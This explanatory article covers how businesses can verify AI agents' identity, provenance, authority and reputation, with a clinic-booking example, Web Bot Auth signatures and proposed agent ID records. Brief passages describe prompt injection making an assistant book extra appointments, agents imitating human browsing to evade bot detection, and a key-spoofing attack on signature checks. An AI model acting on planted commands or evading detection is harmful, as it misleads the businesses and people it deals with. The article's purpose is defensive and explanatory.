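# Identity, Provenance and Reputation of AI Agents: How Others Can Decide Whether to Deal with Them

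## What does a stranger need to know before dealing with an AI agent?

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, buying things and sending messages. Many of these tasks bring it into contact with businesses, people and other agents that know nothing about it. The study of agent identity and reputation concerns what these strangers can find out about an agent before deciding whether to deal with it, and on what terms. Much of it borrows from older practices such as passports, powers of attorney, company registers and credit histories. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the relying party is whoever must decide how to respond when the agent approaches them.

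Suppose a clinic's booking desk receives a message, written by an AI agent, through the form on its website. The message requests a Thursday appointment for a patient named Joan Pratt, gives her date of birth and mentions a sore knee. The clinic is the relying party and Pratt, if the message is truthful, is the principal. The operator might be a large technology company or Pratt's nephew, running the agent on a spare laptop.

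The receptionist cannot even tell that software wrote the message. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe website visits that pass from a person to an agent and back again, so the visitor is not always just one or the other. Pratt, for example, could type her own name into the form and leave the rest to her assistant.

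The clinic also doesn't know who runs the agent or whom it acts for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal machinery to govern AI systems, lists four things an organisation doesn't know when a customer's agent contacts it: who the customer is, whether the customer has authorised this agent at all, how far the authority reaches, and whether today's agent is the one the customer set up. The last is easy to overlook. Pratt may well have an assistant, but something else may be writing to the clinic.

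The clinic knows just as little about the agent's past. The agent may have booked slots at six clinics last month and let five lapse. If it lets this clinic's slot lapse too, the clinic has nobody to call. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. Investigators traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI, but Hadfield and her co-authors warn that future attacks could be harder to attribute.

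How much of this the clinic needs to know depends on the request. Hadfield and colleagues note that people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and say agents' duties to identify themselves should vary in the same way. If an agent books a flu jab, the worst result for the clinic is an empty quarter of an hour. Moving an operation or reading out a list of medicines could do Pratt real harm, so the clinic would want proof of nearly everything first.

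### How common such visits are

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that automated programs made 57.4% of requests for web pages, based on figures from Cloudflare. Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic for websites, and more than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). The measure counts requests for HTML pages, not visitors (Cloudflare Radar, *Worldwide Overview*), and a research agent may run some twenty searches to answer one question, according to a researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* Most of these programs are not agents, and search indexers and scrapers have been numerous for years. PPC Land reported that people made only 43.5% of such requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the widely repeated claim that machines first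 overtook people in June 2026.

AI bots alone account for a smaller share, 13% of all web traffic, according to figures from the data company 51Degrees cited by Benjamin (2026) in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*. That share includes bots that only harvest text. Agents that complete a purchase are rarer, and made under 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). But AI agent traffic is growing. The security firm DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in the third quarter of 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. All these counts probably miss some agents, because detection systems recognise only software that announces itself or matches a known pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was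 right*, notes that agents that imitate human browsing routinely evade detection.

### Identity, provenance, authority, reputation and consent

People who call an agent "verified" or "trusted" may mean any of five things, and the clinic can have any one of them without the other four.

Identity concerns which agent this is. Suppose the message carries a number and proof that the same sender used that number last Tuesday. The clinic then has only an identifier, a unique name or number that refers to one agent. Hadfield and colleagues compare such an identifier to a licence plate, which means little until somebody looks it up. It is also harder to decide what counts as the same agent than what counts as the same person, because an operator can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and technologies, adds that the same instruction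 may lead to different actions on different runs, so the clinic cannot recognise an agent by how it behaves, as it might recognise a regular caller. The survey proposes cryptographically tying each short-lived copy to the person or organisation behind it.

Provenance is the record of where the agent comes from: its developer, model, version and operator, and any agents that created it. Even with solid proof that a well-known company's current booking assistant wrote the message, the clinic would not know which copy of the assistant wrote it, since a million might be running, or whether Pratt asked it to. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) uses the word more narrowly. It lists provenance as one of five parts of "Know Your Agent", a counterpart to the checks that banks make on customers, and defines it as the evidence that links a single action to a user's instruction, a model version and a tool.

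Authority covers what the agent may do, and for whom. Pratt could telephone the clinic and tell the receptionist to accept a booking from whoever quotes the word "heron". When her assistant quotes it, the clinic has her permission but doesn't know what software it is dealing with. Anyone who overheard the call could also use the word. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* treats the difference between authority and ability as the key distinction. An assistant that holds Pratt's email password can cancel her operation even if she never allowed it to. This difference may come to matter in law. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, when the customer brings the agent, the same reasoning would raise the question of whether the customer authorised what it said, and that organisations'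 current procedures for taking on customers produce no evidence either way.

An agent's reputation rests on its past behaviour. Clinics might share a list that credits one brand of assistant with two hundred kept appointments. If a message then arrives under that brand's name, the clinic cannot tell whether the record, though genuine, belongs to the sender. An agent can also have a proven identity but no record of good conduct, a case familiar enough that Cloudflare tests for the two separately. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and to refrain from abuse, for instance by keeping its rate of requests reasonable. In October 2026 the company added continuous checks on conduct because, as its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) explains, identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour. The point is sound, although Cloudflare has an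 interest in making it because it sells bot management.

Consent is the relying party's agreement to be approached or used by an agent, and the relying party can limit or withdraw it. A clinic that announces "any software may book a flu jab here" has consented without knowing anything about who will come. If it instead takes bookings only by telephone, from patients themselves, it has not consented, however good an agent's credentials are. The other four can inform the clinic's decision but cannot replace its consent, which only the clinic can give.

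### Why a self-declared name proves nothing

When a browser asks a website for a page, it sends a line of text called the user-agent string, which names the browser and its version. Agents and crawlers send one too. For example, OpenAI's software uses the name ChatGPT-User when it fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. The string doesn't prove who sent it. As Rijo explains, any program can copy it, so a scraper can use the name ChatGPT-User, and ChatGPT's fetcher could use the name Chrome.

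Some websites refuse a program because of the name it gives, even when that name is false. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing the user-agent string but keeping the software, network address and technical details of the connection the same. They counted a refusal only if the site had served the page to the same program when it called itself Chrome. When the program called itself ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused it, although none of the requests came from OpenAI. Only 5.7% refused it as an unknown research bot, and 0.5% as Firefox.

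Chen and his co-authors then tested Anthropic's genuine fetcher, which uses the name Claude-User and connects from network addresses that Anthropic publishes, on a sample of 326 pages. It retrieved 77% of the pages that had blocked the researchers' own program when it used the same name. Sites that judge software by name alone therefore penalise programs that identify themselves honestly but can't prove it, and they don't stop programs that lie. Software gets much better access with a name that sites can check, but few agents offered one at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable names and addresses.

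Many agents declare no name. Those that work through an ordinary browser send that browser's generic string, and *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect them, concludes that neither the string nor the network address distinguishes them from people. Detection systems that guess from other signs can block real traffic by mistake. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which such systems partly blocked 7% to 15% of it.

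Longer descriptions have the same weakness as short names. Some agents come with an "Agent Card", a file that states who operates them and what they can do. The operator writes the card and no third party vouches for it, so a malicious operator can publish any card it likes, as *AI Identity* observes. The clinic could read three pages about Pratt's assistant and still not know whether any of it was true.

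### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature gives the clinic something it can check. It works in three steps.

1. The operator's computer generates two linked numbers, called keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one would take even a very fast computer an impractically long time.
2. To sign a message, the agent's software puts the message and the private key through a fixed calculation. The result is the signature, a string of characters that travels with the message.
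3. The clinic's software puts the message, the signature and the public key through a second calculation, which gives a yes or a no.

The signature on a message *m* is *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), where *sk* is the private key. Checking it with the public key *pk*, written Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), gives yes. In practice, nobody without *sk* can produce a signature that passes this check for a message the key's holder never signed. If someone changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in transit, the check fails. Unlike a password, the private key cannot leak from the clinic, because the clinic never learns it. A thief could still copy the signed message and send it again, so careful signers include the intended recipient and a short expiry time in what they sign.

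A successful signature check means that the holder of a certain private key signed the message. It doesn't establish whose key it is, because anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a famous company.

Certificates address this gap. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called the certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The clinic's software checks the signature with the authority's own public key, which the maker of the browser or operating system installed in advance. It then checks the name and date, confirms that the authority has not withdrawn the certificate, and uses the sender's public key from the certificate to check the message. Browsers do much the same whenever they open a secure website. Often one authority vouches for another, in a chain that ends with a key the software already holds. The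 clinic still has to trust the authorities, because if one is careless or dishonest, a false certificate will pass every check. An operator can also publish its public key on its own web domain, and the scheme for signed web requests that Rijo describes requires this. The clinic then relies on whoever controls the domain.

The same technique can be used to make credentials, which are digitally signed statements about an agent or its principal that others can check. An example is a statement that Joan Pratt allows the holder of a particular key to book appointments for her until the end of the year. A developer can also sign a statement of provenance, and another clinic can sign a report that the agent kept its appointments. The signature establishes whose key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

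### From one booking to a general answer

The clinic can check a signature, but most of its decision remains. It has to settle which facts about an agent are worth asking for, and the operator needs a way to prove that the message came from its service. Pratt's assistant should be able to show that she sent it without telling every website it visits who she is and what is wrong with her knee. Somebody has to keep the registries where strangers look up such facts, and whoever keeps them may be able to shut others out. It is also a question whether records of past conduct can keep an agent honest if it can come back tomorrow under a new name, and whether ratings of agents have worked where people have tried them. Once the clinic has the facts it wants and has posted its terms, it matters whether agents will keep to them and whether the clinic may turn away an assistant that its own patient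 sent. The receptionist has a stake too, having been approached by an agent without being asked first. Each of these questions also requires asking how much of the answer rests on evidence and what would settle the rest.

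## What would a minimum identity record for an agent contain?

Pratt's assistant could send a short identity record with its message, and the clinic's software could read it before the receptionist saw the message. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a record of this kind, called an ID, which consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. An attribute is any fact that could help someone decide how to deal with the agent, such as the operator's name or a list of past incidents. The ID either contains the attributes or links to them.

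The identifier refers to an instance, which is one user and one history of interaction, or roughly a single chat session. If Pratt asks her assistant to find a clinic and her neighbour asks the same product to find a plumber, they are using two instances. Both run on the same model, but they may behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because one has malfunctioned or been taken over by an attacker. If the clinic complains that an assistant booked four slots and used none, the operator can use the identifier to find the session and see where the instructions came from, whereas it might have to search a million sessions if it had only the product's name.

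Older identifiers don't single out one agent across different services. A user account covers all of a customer's agents. An API token, a password that one program gives another, usually works at only one service, so the clinic and a hotel would know the same agent by unrelated strings. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people learn when they are dealing with an AI system, but they may still not know which one.

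### What the attributes describe

Chan and colleagues sort attributes into four kinds. Behaviour covers what the agent has done, especially incidents in which it caused trouble. Properties are facts about how developers built and tested the agent, which they usually publish in a system card. Context is the text that steers this instance, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any notes the agent has kept from earlier sessions. Relationships are the instance's links to other instances, such as an agent that created it or agents it created.

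Each kind of fact can cover one instance or many. A list of incidents might concern only this session, all sessions by the same user, one version of the product, or every version. It can also be limited to one type of relying party. The paper's example is a list of all incidents that involved hospitals and the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024. The clinic would learn most from a list of what this version has done at other clinics. A list about the session would be useless because the session began four minutes ago, and a list about the whole product could have thousands of entries, most of them about shopping.

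Not every reader should see every attribute. The system prompt may contain details about Pratt's health, but it may also contain a "jailbreak", text that makes a model ignore its safety rules. Under selective disclosure, the operator would keep the prompt private and tell the clinic only whether it contains a jailbreak. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see a user's identity. They admit that this approach can't stop someone who receives a fact from passing it on.

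### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

An agent's identity record could work like an aircraft's tail number. The number identifies one particular aircraft, such as a single Boeing 747, and a regulator can use it to look up that aircraft's incidents and repairs, down to individual subsystems. Chan and colleagues want IDs to make the same kind of look-up possible for agents, although software can do several things that an aircraft cannot.

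An operator can copy a model or an agent's keys any number of times, whereas nobody can quickly duplicate a 747 along with its wear and repair history. *AI Identity*, the survey of standards, points out that no cryptographic check distinguishes the copies. Only tying an identifier to particular hardware could guarantee that it belongs to just one copy.

An instance can also split in two. If Pratt asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, neither conversation affects the other. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, linked to the original. They would treat a saved session that she reopens as the same instance, because its earlier instructions and incidents still affect what it does. A team of several agents would get a new ID linked to its members' IDs.

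Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, can change its behaviour enough to make old records misleading. A 747, by contrast, keeps its tail number when mechanics replace an engine, and its old records remain useful. The paper therefore divides an agent's identifier into an instance part and a system part. Every instance of a product shares the system part, which changes when the model is fine-tuned or replaced.

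These rules work only if the operator notices what has happened. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session and continue it under a new identifier with no history, or combine two agents on a private computer where neither operator can see the result. Operators could search one user's sessions for similar text, but Chan and colleagues think such intrusive checks may suit only high-stakes uses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) broadens the idea of an instance to include its memory and tools. This fits today's longer-lived agents better, but it lets more change while the identifier stays the same.

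### Provenance

A full provenance record would name an agent's developer, model, version, operator and related agents, as well as the sources of its instructions. A stranger can check much more of this in some cases than in others.

Developers already describe their models in system cards and model cards. *AI Identity* notes that a model card doesn't prove that the model now running is the one it describes. These documents may also be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, according to Chan and colleagues. The software security tools SLSA and Sigstore let developers keep verifiable records of how they trained and deployed a model. The survey also describes a proposal to put a hash of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from its parameters, into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model would invalidate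 the document. The clinic would still need attestation, signed evidence of what software is running, to know that the model with that fingerprint wrote the message.

The operator is often a different company from the developer, and there may be a chain of operators. One company may run a model for another, which modifies it and offers it to the public. Chan and colleagues leave these chains for later work. The clinic would presumably want the record to name the company nearest to Pratt, since that company can find her session and stop it.

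Links between ancestor and descendant agents matter most when one agent sets others to work. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates many sub-agents, perhaps through different operators, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back from the sub-agents to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police can already trace network addresses, so the IDs might only save them time, and that a scammer could choose operators that don't issue IDs.

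The sources of an agent's instructions are the hardest part of provenance to establish. The assistant works from its operator's system prompt, Pratt's request, and the web pages and emails it reads along the way. An attacker may have planted commands in those pages or emails, which is called prompt injection. If a page tells the assistant to book five slots instead of one, the record of its developer, model and operator will still be accurate. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could read the agent's history, look for planted commands and add a certificate to the ID if it finds none. That party would then see everything, including private details such as the sore knee. As an alternative, Chan and colleagues suggest that it could test the running agent's behaviour. According to the survey, even complete provenance cannot establish whether what an agent does matches what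 its principal wanted.

### When to believe an ID

The clinic can rely on an ID only if four things are true. For each of three of these, Chan and colleagues describe an attack and a possible defence.

| What must be true | Attack | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic received the same ID that its author created | Tampering: someone alters the ID on its way | An encrypted connection |
| The supposed author really created it | ID spoofing: an attacker writes an ID and puts the operator's name on it | The author's digital signature |
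| The ID belongs to the instance that sent the message | Instance spoofing: an attacker attaches somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent | A cryptographic tie between the ID and each message |
| The clinic trusts the author | None listed | None proposed |

Instance spoofing is easy to overlook, because an ID that a thief copies from one of Pratt's messages is still a real record from a real operator and passes the signature check. To tie IDs to messages, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content. Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signed web requests, addresses a similar problem for whole services.

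Chan and colleagues do not address the question of whom to trust. They also distinguish a verifiable ID from an accurate one, since an honest author may sign an ID that contains a mistake. People who come to rely on IDs that attackers can copy may accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

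### Who answers for the agent

An agent has no legal standing, so a clinic cannot recover lost money from it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* addresses this problem through identity binding, in which someone confirms the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions. The user is the obvious party to link, but an employer, a supervisor or an insurer may also bear some of the responsibility.

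Binding does not require anyone to publish a name. The clinic might learn only that a real person is responsible for the assistant. Or a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a legal claim requires it, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Many services already know whose account an agent is using because the user has logged in, but some know only a pseudonym. The paper reports finding no comparable system for two agents that meet each other, or for people other than the user who take responsibility.

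The same paper adds certification, in which a third party makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent. These claims might cover what data the agent collects, which tools it can use and how much it may do without asking permission. The ID would contain or link to the certificates, so a stranger could find them in one place.

An ID is useful only if the other side can recognise it, so ID systems are hard to get started. Pratt's operator gains nothing by issuing IDs that no clinic's software can read, whereas a company that installs a way to undo its own agents' mistakes benefits at once, even if nobody else does. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, digital platforms will probably be crucial to getting identity binding widely adopted.

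Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, not universal use. They would begin where agents can affect the world most, mainly in large payments and in contact with people through telephone services, online messaging or platforms for hiring workers. A message to a receptionist seems to fall within that group. Even there, they would let unidentified agents use services, though a provider might limit how many requests such agents could make.

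There are good reasons for this restraint. The authors argue from hypothetical cases and report no trials. Someone who runs an agent at home has no company to issue an ID, so a strict rule would shut them out or force them to use a commercial service. The authors suggest automating the process, as Let's Encrypt did with free website certificates. IDs could also weaken privacy. An identifier alone does not reveal who Pratt is, but the times and details in an incident report might, and websites could use a long-lasting identifier to track her agent, as they track people with cookies. Once IDs exist, companies may also press for more data in them and use it to rank users.

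### What standards cover so far

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, opened a consultation on agent identity in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked which facts are essential to an agent's identity and whether those facts should stay fixed or last only as long as a task. Their project would also track the origin of prompts and data. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

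Booth and colleagues restricted this project to agents within an organisation, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. NIST's planned guide would apply if the clinic gave its own agent access to the appointments calendar, but it would not help the clinic with Pratt's assistant.

In August, NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on the responses, explained why visiting agents are harder to handle. The post says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Many people instead give an agent their own passwords. If Pratt did this with her patient account, the clinic's logs would show that she had logged in herself. An employer can forbid the practice among its staff, but a business has little or no control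 over the agents its customers bring. The post mentions work by the FIDO industry group on credentials that link an agent to its user, which it describes as still at an early stage. NIST promised a second post on principles for durable design, and on 27 October Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). None of these documents is a standard, and NIST has not yet published its planned practice guide.

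Other organisations have written standards that agents can use, but *AI Identity* found none that covers an agent's whole life cycle, from issuing credentials to overseeing its conduct. It assessed ten standards, drafts, regulations and guidelines, and rated only one, the pair of related frameworks WIMSE and SPIFFE, as ready for use. These frameworks give short-lived certificates to running programs. The issuing software first checks details such as the account a program runs under and the software package it came from. The certificate proves which program is running, but nothing about the model's instructions or its next action.

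Existing standards cover permission less well. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app" screens, works when one person authorises one program. If Pratt's assistant passes the booking to a scheduling agent, and that agent passes it to another, no standard in practical use lets the clinic trace the chain back to her. On-behalf-of credentials, which name both the user and the agent, solve part of this problem. The oversight guidelines the survey reviewed describe risks well but give organisations few controls they could build.

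The boundary between organisations is the weakest point for the clinic. According to the survey, a service there may have no prior reason to trust whoever issued a credential, and no shared terms for what the credential permits. Practice inside companies is not much better. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys, according to figures the survey cites.

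### A record for the clinic's visitor

Suppose that a fictional company, Fernhill, runs Pratt's assistant. For a routine booking, a record with six entries would be enough.

| Entry | Content | Use to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sender | AI agent acting for a person | The receptionist knows that software wrote the message |
| Identifier | fernhill-4.2:7c19e0 | A complaint can refer to one session |
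| Operator | Fernhill Ltd, with a staffed telephone line | Somebody can stop the agent or correct a mistake |
| System and version | Fernhill Assistant 4.2 | The clinic can look up known faults |
| Validity | Tuesday, 10:02 to 11:02 | Nobody can reuse the record next week |
| Signature | Fernhill's, covering the record, the message and the clinic's web address | The record belongs to this message and this recipient |

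Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that operators provide a different core: a system card, a database of the system's incidents, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant agents. They don't list the operator's contact details separately, although two of their three main scenarios depend on somebody reaching the operator. For a flu jab, a working telephone number is more useful to the clinic than a system card, which a receptionist has no time to read. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear what information would justify turning an agent away, but it is easier to say what the clinic needs after something has gone wrong.

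More serious requests call for further entries.

| Further entry | Content | When the clinic should ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Pratt's signed permission to manage her appointments | Moving or cancelling an appointment, including an operation |
| Responsible person | An intermediary holds the name | Deposits, or repeated missed appointments |
| Incidents | Two double bookings at clinics by version 4.2 | Scarce or expensive appointments |
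| Related agents | The ID of a household planner that created this instance | Requests in bulk, or through a chain of agents |
| Developer and model | The developer's name, the model's version and its system card | Any exchange of medical information |
| Sources of instructions | A certificate that a check found no planted commands | Reading out medicines, or changing an operation |

Neither table has an entry for Pratt's name. The clinic needs the name to make the booking and can read it in the message, but the record goes to every website the assistant visits, so it should not contain the name. For the same reason, the second half of the identifier should change with each session. The clinic then cannot tell on its own that one patient's assistant has missed three appointments under three different numbers, but Fernhill can if it keeps its logs until a complaint about Thursday's appointment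 arrives.

If Pratt's nephew runs the assistant on his laptop, he can fill in the same six entries and sign them with his own key. The clinic would then have his telephone number but no independent evidence that it is his. The clinic could reasonably accept this record for a flu jab and ask Pratt to ring about anything more serious.

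## How can an agent prove which service sent it?

Fernhill's identity record ends with a signature, but the clinic can't check it without Fernhill's public key. Web Bot Auth gives websites a standard place to find such keys. It attaches a signature to each request sent over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and agents use to request web pages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version, which builds on a general February 2024 standard for signing web requests. For Pratt's booking, it would work as follows.

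1. Fernhill generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its servers.
2. It publishes the public key in a file on its own web domain, called a key directory. Every operator puts this file at the same path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. When the assistant contacts the clinic, Fernhill's software signs chosen parts of the request. It then adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel ahead of the message. Signature holds the signature itself, Signature-Input lists the signed parts, and Signature-Agent names the domain with the key directory.
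4. The clinic's server fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key and confirms that it hasn't expired.

If the server can't fetch the directory, it can't tell whether the request is genuine, since Fernhill's website may be down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified, not forged.

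### One signed request

Pratt's booking might arrive in this form, with the long random strings cut short:

```
POST /appointments HTTP/1.1
Host: clinic.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:Xk3v...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://fernhill.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796724120;expires=1796727720;
    keyid="h7Tq...";nonce="p0Zr...";tag="web-bot-auth"
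Signature: sig1=:Lw9c...:
```

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The result of signing all the listed parts | Forgery by a program that merely copies Fernhill's name |
| signature-agent | The domain with Fernhill's key directory | Replacing Fernhill's domain with another |
| @authority | The clinic's domain | Use of the same request against another site |
| @method, @path | "Send a form" and "the appointments page" | Use for something else at the clinic, such as a cancellation |
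| content-digest | A fingerprint of the message text | Changing Thursday to Friday |
| created, expires | Tuesday, 10:02 to 11:02 | Replay next week |
| nonce | A random string for one use only | Replay within the hour, if the clinic remembers the string |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key | Nothing by itself; it tells the server which key to use |
| tag | The name of the scheme | Passing off a signature that Fernhill made for another purpose |

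Fernhill has signed more than the draft requires. The method, path and message text are optional, so a signature need only cover the clinic's domain, the key directory and the details in the last four rows, except the nonce. Anyone who obtained a request signed that way could attach its signature to a different message and send it to the clinic until the signature expired. Meunier and Major left out the message text because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has none. But a booking's text contains everything the clinic cares about, so the clinic should require the signature to cover the content digest.

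Signatures in use vary in how much of a request they cover. The programmer Simon Willison examined a request from ChatGPT in August 2025 and found that its signature covered the domain, method and path, included a nonce and lasted an hour. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a nonce before. A more careful site can refuse the first request and ask for a new signature that covers a random string the site chooses.

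### Changed, borrowed and stolen keys

A site recognises Fernhill by the address of its key directory, so Fernhill can replace its keys and still be recognised. To do this, it publishes the new key beside the old one for a while and then removes the old one.

The site must record which directory each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key in his own directory and sends the clinic a request that correctly names that directory, so the clinic's server stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but names Fernhill's directory. If the server looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it finds the attacker's key, accepts the signature, and attributes the request to Fernhill. Fernhill has no way to notice, because nobody has fetched its directory.

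If someone steals Fernhill's private key, all Fernhill can do is remove the matching public key from its directory. The draft provides no way to warn sites, so each site keeps accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In Meunier and Major's example directory, a copy stays valid for a day.

### The standard and its users

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that October. On 1 September 2026, the group adopted the protocol draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. Adoption makes the draft the group's own work, but the text can still change.

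Companies implemented drafts of the standard before the text was final, and their versions now differ. The September draft requires a label in front of the directory's address, like the "sig1" in Fernhill's request. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators, warns that requests with such a label will fail Cloudflare's check. But Google's signed requests include one, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. If both documents are accurate, Cloudflare can't verify Google's signatures, though Cloudflare's guide may be out of date.

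OpenAI began signing its agent's requests on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome. It also signs requests from a newer product, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which its customers run their own agents. Rijo reports that Amazon signs with a key belonging to the service and plans separate keys for customers. Until then, a site can tell that such a request came through Amazon, but not which customer's agent sent it. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests.

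Meta's assistant Muse, which browses and shops for people, sends most of the agent requests that one security firm sees (Southern, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, 2026). Muse used not to identify itself. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta started signing some requests from Muse and from one of its search crawlers around 12 October 2026, according to Jérôme Segura of DataDome. Meta had not announced the change by the end of that month, and Segura was still seeing relatively few signed requests. He gave no percentage, and Google gives none for its own agent, so it is hard to say how much agent traffic a site could verify this way.

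Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites behind its network. The draft is meant to work between strangers, but Cloudflare counts an operator's requests as verified only after the operator has registered its key directory. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* also lists the hosting companies Vercel and Akamai as verifiers. A site can also check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek does for ChatGPT. SeatGeek's engineers warn that small mistakes, such as assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order, make genuine signatures fail. They found such errors by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the results. A clinic would presumably leave signature checking to its web host.

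### Network addresses and reverse DNS

Signatures are an alternative to two older checks, both based on the IP address a request comes from. With an IP list, the operator publishes the addresses its software uses, and the site checks whether the request came from one of them. With reverse DNS, the site looks up the name registered for the address, then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because an impostor could give their own address a Google name, for example, but couldn't make Google's records point back to that address.

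Sites still identify agents mainly by user-agent string and IP address. Google calls this method the de facto standard and advises sites to keep using it because many of Google's requests are unsigned. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's fetcher got much better access when its requests came from published IP addresses.

Addresses are a poor way to identify agents in rented data centres, though. The cloud company that owns an address lists it, and the agent's operator lists it too, but neither list reliably shows who is renting the machine today. A small operator could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major note that this is expensive and that the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. A signature remains valid wherever the agent runs, and it can distinguish two agents that share an address.

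Neither method helps much with an agent that runs in the customer's own browser and looks like the customer. Pratt's nephew could publish a key on his own domain, but then every site his agent visited could recognise him. For this reason, Meunier and Major discourage keys that belong to one identifiable person.

Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for managers, gives the rule "No signature, no entry" for requests with serious consequences. But Meunier and Major hold that, in general, a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat unsigned traffic differently. The clinic could reasonably require a signature before software cancels an operation. If it required one for every visit, it would turn away much of Google's and Meta's agent traffic and most of its patients, whose browsers don't sign anything.

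### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature ties the request to Fernhill's key directory, but it doesn't show that Fernhill is honest, or even that it is the Fernhill the receptionist has heard of. A fraudster who registers a similar domain can also sign his requests, and he can switch to another domain after a complaint. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

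The signature also doesn't identify the model, so Fernhill could switch to a cheaper one and keep the same key. The signature wouldn't reveal prompt injection either. If planted commands make the assistant book five slots, Fernhill's servers will sign all five requests. *AI Identity* finds that no kind of credential it examines can establish whether someone has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

The signature also doesn't identify the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels that agent an "intermediary", meaning that its end users can control what it does. They all share OpenAI's signature, so a site that blocks it because of one abusive user blocks all the others. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID to address this, which lets a site act against a single account behind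 a shared agent.

A request may also pass through several services. If Pratt's assistant uses another company's remote browser, both can sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the assistant's. The clinic would then know that the browser company forwarded a request with Fernhill's signature on it, but not whether Fernhill had authorised that company to act. Cloudflare checks an agent's conduct separately from its identity.

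### Attestation from secure hardware

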